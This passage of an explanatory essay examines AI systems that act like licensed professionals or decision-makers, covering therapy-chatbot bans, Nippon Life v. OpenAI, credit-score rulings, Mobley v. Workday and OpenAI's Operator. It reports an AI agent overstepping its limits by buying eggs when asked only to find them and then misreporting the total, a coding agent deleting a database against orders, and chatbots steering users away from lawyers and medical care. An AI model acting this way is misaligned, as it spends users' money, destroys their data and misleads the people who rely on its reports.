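The act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. A general-purpose chatbot that answers a question about panic attacks is probably permitted, while a character that advertises itself as a therapist is not. A long conversation in which a general-purpose chatbot gradually starts to act like a therapist is hard to classify, and it may be the most common of the three cases. By November 2026, Illinois, Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont had banned AI therapy chatbots, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026).

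California law already barred people from using words or letters, such as professional titles, that falsely imply a health care licence. AB 489, in force since January 2026, applies those bans to companies that develop or deploy AI systems. It covers both a system's advertising and its "functionality", which includes what it tells users. It also forbids an AI system to imply that a licensed human is providing its advice or assessments. The boards that license health professionals enforce the law, and each prohibited use is a separate violation.

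"Emilie" would be an easy case under AB 489. A chatbot that says it is an AI and then works out a drug regimen for the user would probably comply, because it has claimed no licence. The California law therefore addresses false claims about who is speaking but does not regulate the advice. Illinois regulates the service itself, which requires a boundary that is harder to draw. AB 489 also covers only health care, so it does not apply to a chatbot that seems to be a lawyer.

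### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

In the leading American dispute over legal advice from a chatbot, the chatbot did not claim to be a lawyer. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois on 4 March 2026 (Pierga, 2026, *GPT, Esquire*). *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) gives the fullest account. According to Nippon, Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and signed a release. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her that the release ruled it out. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and ChatGPT agreed that he had. She dismissed her lawyers and filed two lawsuits and more than 60 documents, all written by ChatGPT. One of them contained an invented citation.

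Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, aiding an abuse of the legal process, and practising law without a licence. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI faces US lawsuit alleging ChatGPT practised law without licence*). It has also asked for a permanent injunction against ChatGPT giving individuals legal advice (AI Law Wiki, *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation*), which would affect far more people than the damages.

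In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law (The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026)). It also argued that Nippon should pursue the people who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026).

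Much depends on whether ChatGPT is a tool that Dela Torre used or a service that OpenAI performed for her. American litigants may represent themselves and use a book of forms, but this exemption covers only the litigants. Kalish points out that an unlicensed friend who gave Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law. ChatGPT is more like the friend than the book, since it read her letters, assessed her lawyer's conduct and wrote documents for her particular case. But it has no legal personality, so a court that saw a service here would have to treat OpenAI as the one performing it.

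Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT as a tool that "advances access to justice" while describing it as a text predictor that cannot know or intend anything. The two descriptions are compatible, since a tool can be useful without knowing anything. The second description helps OpenAI against the claims of interference and aiding abuse, which require knowledge or intent. It helps much less against the licensing claim, because practice rules generally apply to what someone did, regardless of what they knew. Nippon answers that the relevant intent is OpenAI's own, shown in how it trained the model, and alleges that OpenAI knew of the conversations from monitoring chats.

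Nippon's case also has weaknesses. Nippon sued under an act written for unlicensed individuals, although Illinois has a newer statute, from 1917, that bars corporations from providing legal services and that Kalish considers the obvious fit. Nippon is also an unusual plaintiff. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court explained the older act as protecting litigants from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". The litigant here was Dela Torre, and Nippon was her opponent. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

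### Trust in accuracy and belief in authority

If Nippon's account is right, Dela Torre preferred ChatGPT's opinion to that of her own lawyer. She may have thought ChatGPT was more likely to be correct, which is trust in its accuracy. She may also have thought it was entitled to judge a lawyer, which is belief in its authority. A person can have one without the other. A patient can doubt a doctor's diagnosis while accepting that the doctor is the one to make it, and a reader can trust an encyclopaedia without feeling bound by it. Correcting a false claim to a licence mainly affects belief in authority, whereas most experiments measure trust in accuracy.

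*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments of the second kind, the first three with psychology undergraduates. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, a language model told to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible, even if it was false. In the first four conversations, the advisor was always right, right half the time or always wrong. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to its answer.

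| Experiment and fifth question | Advisor always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: correct answers shown after each conversation; participant unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: correct answers not shown; participant unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: correct answers shown; participant confident and correct | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: correct answers not shown; participant confident and correct | 38% | not tested | 48% |

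Participants who saw the correct answers learned to discount a bad advisor, but not completely. After four wrong answers in a row, 61% of those who were unsure still took its advice, when about 40% would have switched by chance. Participants who never saw the correct answers followed the bad advisor about as often as the good one. The difference between 38% and 48% in the last row could easily be due to chance. The third experiment also compared conversation with a one-line hint. Conversation persuaded 42% of participants and the hint 17%, so the advisor's arguments had an effect beyond its track record. In the fourth experiment, participants followed language models 83% of the time and human advisors 65%.

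These conditions were unusually favourable to persuasion, because the model was told to persuade, few people could check the answers to the puzzles, and the participants had no stake in the outcome. The result on feedback still matters for professional advice, where feedback is often slow or unclear. Someone whose mood improves after a month of talking to a therapy character can't tell whether the character helped. Dela Torre's motions would have brought her clearer feedback, but only after she had dismissed her lawyers. The advisor in these experiments claimed no licence or profession, so the experiments did not test how much a false title adds to its influence.

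A disclaimer that a system is not a doctor limits the authority it claims. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often models include one. They put 500 medical questions, based on patients' online searches, three times each to models released between 2022 and 2025, and counted only explicit statements that the system was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The average rate fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers.

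The starting figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and rates varied widely between companies. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. The researchers also used the developers' programming interfaces, so the test would have missed any standing notice in a consumer app. The fall is still large, and it also occurred in answers about medical images, where the rate dropped from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. For images, the more accurate models tended to include fewer disclaimers. Users of those models had more reason to trust the answers, but were generally warned less often that the model is not a licensed doctor.

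The researchers did not count advice to "consult your physician", because it does not describe the system's own limits. Such advice still sends people to a doctor, so the fall may look steeper than it seemed to patients. But chatbots can drop this advice too. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* describes a suit by a user who nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. He alleges that ChatGPT first told him to see a physician, but in later conversations dropped that advice, suggested specific drug regimens and encouraged him to ignore friends and family who urged him to get care. OpenAI launched a separate product, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026 "to support, not replace, medical care", and the Tech Justice Law Project's *Winters Complaint* (2026) quotes those words against the company.

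Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou studied models' outputs, not whether users read or believed the disclaimers. The best evidence on users' behaviour comes from *Who's in Charge?* by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. One rating was for "authority projection", in which users treat the AI as their superior. In the clearest cases, users called it "Master" or "guru", asked its permission for everyday decisions and wrote things like "you know better than me". Another rating was for users handing over moral judgements, for example by asking whether a partner was "toxic" and receiving a definite verdict.

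Severe cases were rare. The most common severe problem, a risk that the user would form false beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Severe cases of users handing over value judgements were rarer still. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle, healthcare and wellness, which people also discuss with therapists. Users gave conversations rated moderate or severe a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trains its models on users' approval may be rewarding answers that invite deference.

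Sharma, McCain and colleagues come closest to measuring belief in a chatbot's authority, but the authority they studied is personal or moral. A user who calls Claude "Master" doesn't necessarily think it has a professional licence. They also mostly rated the potential for harm, because transcripts seldom show what users did next. A direct test would give two groups the same advice from the same chatbot, which would claim a licence to one group and openly deny having one to the other, and compare how many people in each group followed the advice. None of these studies did that, so the case for rules on professional titles rests more on the deception being wrong than on a measured effect.

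### People who cannot afford a professional

The main argument against strict rules is that many people who ask a chatbot for advice would otherwise get none. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans received no help, or not enough, with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Many of them represent themselves. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of the documents such litigants file. An injunction like the one Nippon wants would take AI help away from people with sound claims as well as bad ones. Bar associations also have an interest in keeping competitors out, so their warnings about quality deserve scrutiny.

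Japan's government plans to revise the rules that reserve work for lawyers and tax accountants so that the rules do not block AI services, according to 정 (2026), in *日, 변호사·세무사 업무 AI 도입 규제 완화 제도 정비 추진*. An expert panel on how far AI may do licensed work first met on 24 November 2026, and the government aims to settle its basic approach by the end of the year, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIが予算超えの注文をしたら誰の責任か* (2026).

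The strength of the argument depends on whether the help is any good. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* mentions a randomised study by the Oxford Internet Institute, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, in which more than 1,200 people worked through medical scenarios. Those who used a chatbot did no better at deciding where to seek care than those who used their usual sources, such as a search engine. The models usually identified a relevant condition when the researchers gave them the full scenario, but participants left out details or misread the replies. Newer models may be better at drawing out the relevant details than those tested, which dated from 2024, but high scores on medical tests do not guarantee useful advice to the public.

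The argument from access is weak against title rules. A person who cannot afford a therapist can still talk to a chatbot after it has to stop claiming a licence. They may even benefit, since someone who believes they already have a licensed therapist has less reason to look for a free clinic or a crisis line. The argument is much stronger against practice rules. Illinois has removed a service that some residents could not replace, and its exemption for self-help materials only partly makes up for that. A state that wanted to keep the help and limit the harm could ban false titles, require systems to state their role clearly when they start to give personal advice, and ban their use only for tasks where a mistake is dangerous and hard for the user to notice.

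Dela Torre's case fits the argument from access poorly. By Nippon's account she had a lawyer, and the lawyer had already answered her question.

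## The SCHUFA credit score: when a recommendation counts as a decision

People can choose whether to take a chatbot's advice, but loan applicants can't choose how much weight a lender gives their credit score. The company that calculates the score can call it information for the lender, and the lender can call it one factor among several. If a court accepts both descriptions, nobody has made an automated decision, and the applicant loses the protections that apply to automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, dealt with this kind of mislabelling in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA.

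### The refused loan

SCHUFA sells businesses information about people's creditworthiness. Its score estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as repay a loan. SCHUFA assigns the person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as others in the group have.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerns a woman, identified only as OQ, who was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

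The lender was not a party to the case, so the judgment does not include its side. The lender could easily have said in turn that SCHUFA was responsible, since lenders generally do not know how the agency calculates a score.

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who refused to order SCHUFA to do more. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

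### The three conditions in Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The CJEU treats this right as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody objects. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented.

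The prohibition applies only if three conditions hold together:

- **There is a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word. The CJEU read it broadly, partly because the regulation's preamble says that a decision "may include a measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. It held that the word can cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
- **The decision rests solely on automated processing.** This depends on which act a court examines. If the court examines the refusal of the loan, a bank employee's involvement may take the case outside Article 22. The CJEU examined the score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced it automatically.
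- **The decision has legal or similarly significant effects.** A score does nothing to an applicant until a lender acts on it. The CJEU relied here on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low.

The CJEU concluded that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives the score "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person scored.

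"Draws strongly" comes from the Wiesbaden court's question, and the CJEU did not define it or set a percentage. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave, so a court with different evidence could reach the opposite conclusion about the same score. Under this test, SCHUFA's legal position also depends on how its customers use the score. SCHUFA could sell identical scores to two banks and be a decision-maker only for the bank that follows them closely, perhaps without knowing which bank that is.

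### The gap in protection and the right to an explanation

The CJEU accepted this awkwardness because applicants would otherwise have had nobody to ask about how their score was calculated. The GDPR entitles a person who faces an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have to give this information, because it would not have made a decision. The lender might have to, but generally would not have the information. The GDPR's other safeguards for automated decisions, such as the right to human intervention, would not apply to the calculation either.

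Credit scoring can still be legal after the ruling, but SCHUFA needs a valid authorisation in law or another exception to the prohibition. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to check whether German law validly authorised SCHUFA's scoring. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts, because the German provision regulated only the use of a score, not its calculation.

The SCHUFA judgment also left open how much a company has to explain, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes. The CJEU answered that question in February 2025, in a case about the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the 2025 judgment, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Yet the information that Dun & Bradstreet later gave CK showed that she had very good credit standing. The company also told her that it had given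 certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", but an Austrian court found this explanation insufficient for her to understand the score. The Vienna court that referred the case to the CJEU feared that the right to information would be worthless if companies could give inaccurate accounts that nobody could check.

The explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's press release. The company must explain the procedure and principles behind the result but need not disclose the algorithm, and a dispute over trade secrets can go to closed proceedings, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The CJEU also suggested that a company might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. Unlike a formula, which most applicants could not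 use, this could show an applicant that one unpaid bill made the difference, so they could check whether the bill is really theirs.

### Following a score in 98 cases, and in 60

Suppose Bank A refuses 98 of 100 loan applicants who score below its cut-off, while Bank B refuses only 60 of 100. Bank A's refusal rate resembles the Wiesbaden court's "almost all cases", so the score very probably counts as a decision. At Bank B, something other than the score settles many of the cases, so an applicant would find it much harder to show that the bank draws strongly on the score.

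The score may still matter a lot at Bank B. If the bank refuses only 10 of every 100 applicants with scores above the cut-off, applicants with low scores are six times as likely to be refused. The CJEU's wording does not settle whether that is enough for the score to count as a decision.

The two figures also don't show whether an employee exercised judgment. Bank A's loan officers might read every file and form a view before seeing the score. If most of the low-scoring applicants have large unpaid debts, careful officers could refuse 98 of them without using the score. Or the officers might see the score first and confirm it within seconds. The bank's decisions would match the score in 98 cases either way, but the score would have determined the outcome only if the officers simply confirmed it. A lower rate doesn't prove that anyone exercised judgment either. Bank B's software might automatically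 approve 40 low-scoring applicants because they are existing customers, without an employee opening any of the 100 files.

Bank A could measure the score's influence by asking its officers to assess the same 100 files without it. If they refused 97, the score would be making little difference, but if they refused 70, it would be turning at least 28 approvals into refusals. The bank could also insert a few deliberately wrong scores and see whether the officers noticed. Applicants can't run these tests and usually don't know the bank's overall refusal rate, so a rule that depends on a lender's internal practice is hard for them to use without help.

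Human judgment can also change the bank's legal position without changing the credit agency's. If a loan officer really weighs the case, the bank's refusal is not "solely" automated. But if the officer concludes after careful thought that the score is the best evidence available and follows it, the bank is drawing strongly on the score, which could still make the score an automated decision by the credit agency.

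### The AI Act's exemption for preparatory work

The EU's AI Act asks a similar question about influence. It places its heaviest duties, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or filter job applications. Article 6(3) exempts a system used in one of the listed areas if it poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must also do at least one of four things:

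- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed, such as polishing the language of a letter;
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter;
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment, such as translating the documents in a file.

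Under the Act, any system in the listed areas that profiles people is high-risk. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example their finances or performance at work, and the CJEU found that SCHUFA's scoring fits the definition. A credit score therefore cannot qualify for the exemption for preparatory tasks, however little weight a lender gives it. A credit agency could not avoid this by arguing, as SCHUFA did in its defence, that it only supplies information on which others decide. Most software that ranks job applicants probably cannot qualify for the exemption either.

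For other systems, the provider is the first to assess whether the exemption applies, and it must document its reasons before putting the system on the market. The provider has an incentive to describe its product as preparatory, and it may know little about how heavily customers will rely on the output.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as credit scoring and hiring, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for those uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until December 2027, an applicant in OQ's position has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

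### *Mobley v. Workday*

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, turned to discrimination law instead. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that use Workday's screening software, and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers.

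The federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability apply to employers, and they define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that Workday could be liable as the employers' legal agent. She had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, so the order does not establish that Workday's software rejected anyone unfairly.

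Lin started from earlier rulings that had held outside companies liable when employers handed them a traditional employer function, such as hiring. Mobley alleged that Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than just applying employers' criteria mechanically. Lin found nothing in the statutes or earlier cases that treated software differently from a person doing the same job. In one of those cases, an outside administrator had calculated retirement benefits in a way that favoured men. Lin wrote that, under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

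She also tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a software company knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the software company were not liable either, nobody would be. The CJEU had closed a similar gap in *SCHUFA*, where one company had the information and another made the final choice.

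Lin's reasoning does not extend to every software company. If an employer sorts workers by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, neither the maker of the spreadsheet software nor the email provider that delivers the rejections has taken part in the choice. Lin also dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination and his claim that Workday was an employment agency, since it did not find candidates for employers. The remaining federal claims were for disparate impact, which means that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to.

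The order does not fit easily with ordinary agency law, which requires the principal to control the legal agent. Lin observed that, according to the allegations, Workday's customers did not tightly control its tools, and she treated this as a reason to hold Workday liable separately. Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* tries to reconcile the order with agency law. Chang argues that employers keep a right of control because they can switch features off, override individual results or end the contract, even if they cannot inspect the software's rules. This shows that employers can stop the software, but not that they can direct how it ranks people. That may be enough, since Chang notes that a principal need not control a legal agent's professional judgment.

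The legal agent in *Mobley* is Workday, not its program, so Lin did not need to decide whether software can be a legal agent. Workday would be acting for the employers, so it would owe applicants no loyalty, only the duty not to discriminate that the statutes impose on employers.

Workday later denied that its software recommends anyone. In the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin noted that Workday's website advertised "job recommendations" and that one of its tools rated how well applicants' skills matched a job, from "strong" to "low". She held that software can participate in a decision without being able to reject anyone automatically. She allowed applicants over 40 to receive notice of the case and join it as a group, regardless of how much weight each employer gave the recommendations. Biased ratings would put older applicants at a disadvantage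 even when the employer often ignores the ratings, as Bank B ignores many low scores.

Chang's test is closer to the CJEU's. A software company is a legal agent if recruiters almost never override its recommendations, but not if they treat its recommendations as one input among several. Chang adds that a human's final say does not necessarily defeat a discrimination claim. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a biased subordinate's act can be a legal cause of a dismissal even though someone else exercised judgment in ordering it.

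Workday has said that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications during the period the case covers. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins Childs Pantazis Fisher & Goldfarb (2026). HR Dive reports that Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law protects employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact. Lin allowed the age claims to continue and in July refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. She had ruled in June that attorney-client privilege protects the data from Workday's bias tests of its software. That makes it harder for the applicants to prove their case, much as trade secrecy hindered OQ.

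Claims under California law also survived in June. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, explains that Lin rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable only if the employer was. Under state law, an employer's legal agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination. State regulations from October 2025 also define "agent" to include anyone who performs an employer's traditional function through an automated decision system. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates, and Chang expects a ruling on the evidence within the next few years.

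In January 2026 another group of applicants took an approach closer to OQ's and sued Eightfold AI under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Eightfold's software makes recommendations for recruiters to review. The Act gives people rights to see and dispute reports that companies compile about them, so the applicants do not have to show that Eightfold made the hiring decision.

### What employees and AI systems have to answer for

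Courts ask which company made a decision, but applicants usually deal with an employee. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who regularly used AI or other decision software. They found that the systems played three roles, which differed in who made the decision and what the workers were accountable for.

| Role of the system | Workers interviewed | Who decides | What the workers answer for |
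|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Six doctors using diagnostic and decision-support software | The doctor | Their own clinical decisions |
| Arbiter | Five bank employees using automated loan approval | The system | Explaining its approvals and refusals to customers |
| Manager | Five workers using software for scheduling, hiring or other management tasks | The system's output is the default | Following the output, or justifying a departure from it |

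The bank employees were in the position that worried the CJEU, because they had to explain refusals without knowing the reasons. One loan officer described two customers in very similar situations who got opposite results, and could only tell the unsuccessful one "I'm sorry". Two branch managers thought the system had been too harsh on customers whose bankruptcies followed medical or natural disasters, but they had few ways to add that context or change the result. Another banker wanted to know "Which levers do I need to pull?" to help a customer qualify. An answer would be close to the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

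The manager role offers another reason a bank might follow a score in 98 of 100 cases. A recruiting director told the researchers that once the AI system had recommended something, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". Employees in that position may form their own view of every case and still follow the system, because agreeing with it requires no explanation. An employer could truthfully call such software advisory, since nobody has to follow its recommendations.

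The sample is small. Each role also came from a different line of work, so some of the differences may reflect medicine, banking and management more than the role of the software.

Experiments suggest that people blame an AI system even when it only gives advice. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) ran two experiments, each with 200 participants, who read about bail cases in which a human or an AI program acted as advisor or decision-maker. Participants blamed the program about as much as a human who had done the same task, but they assigned humans more responsibility for present and future duties. They expected both advisors and decision-makers to justify themselves, whether human or AI.

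*Intelligence Brings Responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) compared AI-powered car warning systems with ordinary ones. Participants saw both as mere tools, but they divided responsibility between the driver and the system only when the system used AI. The AI system also received more credit when the driver avoided an accident than blame when the driver crashed.

A company that calls its software an advisor may therefore get less protection from public blame than it hopes to get in court. These experiments used hypothetical cases, however, and people who have actually lost a loan or a job may divide the blame differently.

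## OpenAI's Operator and the eggs: a question answered with a purchase

A chatbot's advice or a credit score usually costs someone money only after a person or company acts on it, but an AI agent that controls a web browser can act on its own output. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent, Operator, bought a carton of eggs for a journalist who had asked it to find cheap ones.

### The purchase

Technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler described the episode in *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* dates it to 7 February, two weeks after OpenAI released Operator as a preview for subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. The user types a goal into a chat window, and Operator works toward it in its own browser, reading the screen and moving a cursor as a person would.

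Fowler asked Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have ..." and gave his address. To search, Operator needed him to log in to his grocery delivery accounts. His credit cards were saved there, so logging in also gave Operator the means to pay, which he did not think about at the time. Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler replied that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but Operator switched to Instacart. He walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

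The eggs cost $13.19. Delivery, service, priority and bag fees, plus a $3 tip, brought the total to $31.43. Operator reported the purchase only afterwards and gave the total as $19.68, which was $11.75 too low. Fowler thinks Instacart's checkout screen probably obscured some of the fees.

In ordinary English, Fowler had asked for information. "Find" asks for a result, and "I can have delivered" limits the search to shops that deliver. The request has the same form as the Lisbon flight request. But everything else he supplied suited an order as well as a search. A shop needs an address both to quote a delivery fee and to deliver. The login that allowed Operator to search also gave it access to his cards. His remark about adding eggs was about seeing a total on another site, but it could be read as a step towards buying. Fowler could not establish why Operator bought the eggs.

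Mercato also may not have been the cheapest choice for someone who wanted twelve eggs, because reaching its order minimum with eggs alone would have taken four cartons, or $23.96 before any fees. A system acting as an informer would have shown Fowler both totals and let him choose one or neither.

### The missing confirmation

Operator should have stopped before paying. OpenAI said in its launch announcement, which Futurism quotes, that Operator "should ask for approval" before any significant action, such as submitting an order. OpenAI's standing instructions to the model, which Willison (2025) quotes in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, required a final confirmation before the last step of any task with outside effects, including purchases, but added "Do not confirm before adding items to a cart". The final confirmation was therefore the only point between searching and buying at which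 Operator had to ask the user.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety report released with Operator, describes a trial of the model without safeguards on 100 requests like those OpenAI expected from users. The model made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person, a wrongly dated reminder to take medication and a wrong item in a food order. OpenAI then trained the model to ask for confirmation before risky actions. On 607 test tasks, it did so when needed 92% of the time on average.

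The risk from missing 8% of confirmations grows with each risky step Operator takes. If every such step carried the same independent chance of a missed confirmation, there would be a 57% chance that at least one step in ten went ahead without the user's approval. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the 8% is an average across 20 kinds of action and the test tasks were not a sample of real use.

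OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. It said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", and had begun introducing stricter requirements and better detection of ambiguous requests. OpenAI later rebuilt Operator on a newer model, o3, and gave that model extra training on when to ask. AARP, the American organisation for older people, reports that ChatGPT's later agent mode also asks for permission.

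Several things had to go wrong for Operator to buy the eggs. If Fowler had not saved a card, Operator would probably have had to pause for payment details, as it did for passwords. Clearer instructions might have helped too, although in July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's database despite explicit orders to change nothing. Fowler might also have caught the mistake if he had stayed at the screen. Operator had a "watch mode" that paused it when the user became inactive, but only on certain sites, such as email services, and this evidently did not stop the Instacart order.

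A preview of the order would have been the surest protection, because it would have exposed the misreading whatever its cause. The preview would also have needed to be accurate. If Operator had shown Fowler a $19.68 purchase to approve, he would have learned that it was about to place an order, but he would have been approving the wrong price.

Newcomers find it even harder to predict how an AI agent will interpret a request. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people who had never used an AI agent try Operator and a similar product, Manus, to plan holidays, make slides or budget $2,000. Some typed only the first step of a task, intending to give the rest later, and the software treated that step as the whole job. Operator made the opposite error with Fowler, treating the first step as an order to take the next one too.

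Participants also misunderstood what they were supposed to do. When Operator prompted them to "Take Over" the browser to sign in to a slide program, some thought they had to make the slides themselves. One complained, "you're throwing the job back at me". Most participants still finished their tasks and liked the products, so people can have a generally good experience while being unsure who is doing what.

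### 695 incidents

Fowler's case is one of 695 that Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted by what had gone wrong between people and AI agents. They began with two public catalogues of AI failures, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They selected incidents that involved any of 98 products they had identified as AI agents, that the catalogues tagged as "agentic", or that had "agent" or "bot" in the title. Their broad definition included many conversational chatbots.

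After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They excluded 255 because the system was not an AI agent, it had caused no actual failure or harm, or the problem did not arise in its interactions with people. To see what the search had missed, they checked 280 of the records it had left out and found 23 that should have been included. At that rate, the two catalogues would contain almost 230 more, though none of the 23 needed a new category.

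Two researchers read 200 randomly chosen incidents, described each breakdown and grouped the descriptions. The team revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds, ending with 12 kinds of failure. The two researchers then coded 139 incidents separately to check their agreement. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was between 0.74 and 0.93 for the kinds of failure and 0.95 for the level of autonomy. They divided the remaining incidents between them. An incident could have more than one kind of failure.

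The researchers used only two levels of autonomy, coding 453 incidents as low and 242 as high. At low autonomy, the user takes part in each step, for example by reading every reply. At high autonomy, the software leads, and the user delegates the task, approves proposals or reviews its work. Three of the 12 kinds of failure relate most directly to roles.

| Kind of failure | All incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
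|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role: people do not know that they are dealing with an AI system, or what role it is playing | 88 | 63 | 25 |
| Boundary violation: the system reaches further or does more than the user understood they had delegated | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| Overextension of delegated authority: permission for one purpose carries over into other activities | 44 | 16 | 28 |

Boundary violation was the most common of the 12. It appeared in about 38% of incidents at each level of autonomy, while unclear role appeared in 14% of low-autonomy incidents and 10% of high-autonomy ones.

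Both categories are imprecise measures of role misattribution. Unclear role includes cases in which people only mistook a machine for a human, and boundary violation includes failures in which nobody was confused about roles. In one, a student asked an image tool to make her headshot look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. Wang and colleagues use the egg purchase to illustrate boundary violation, but it also involved confusion about roles, because Fowler wanted information and Operator bought the eggs instead. The number of incidents involving role misattribution could therefore be well above or below 88.

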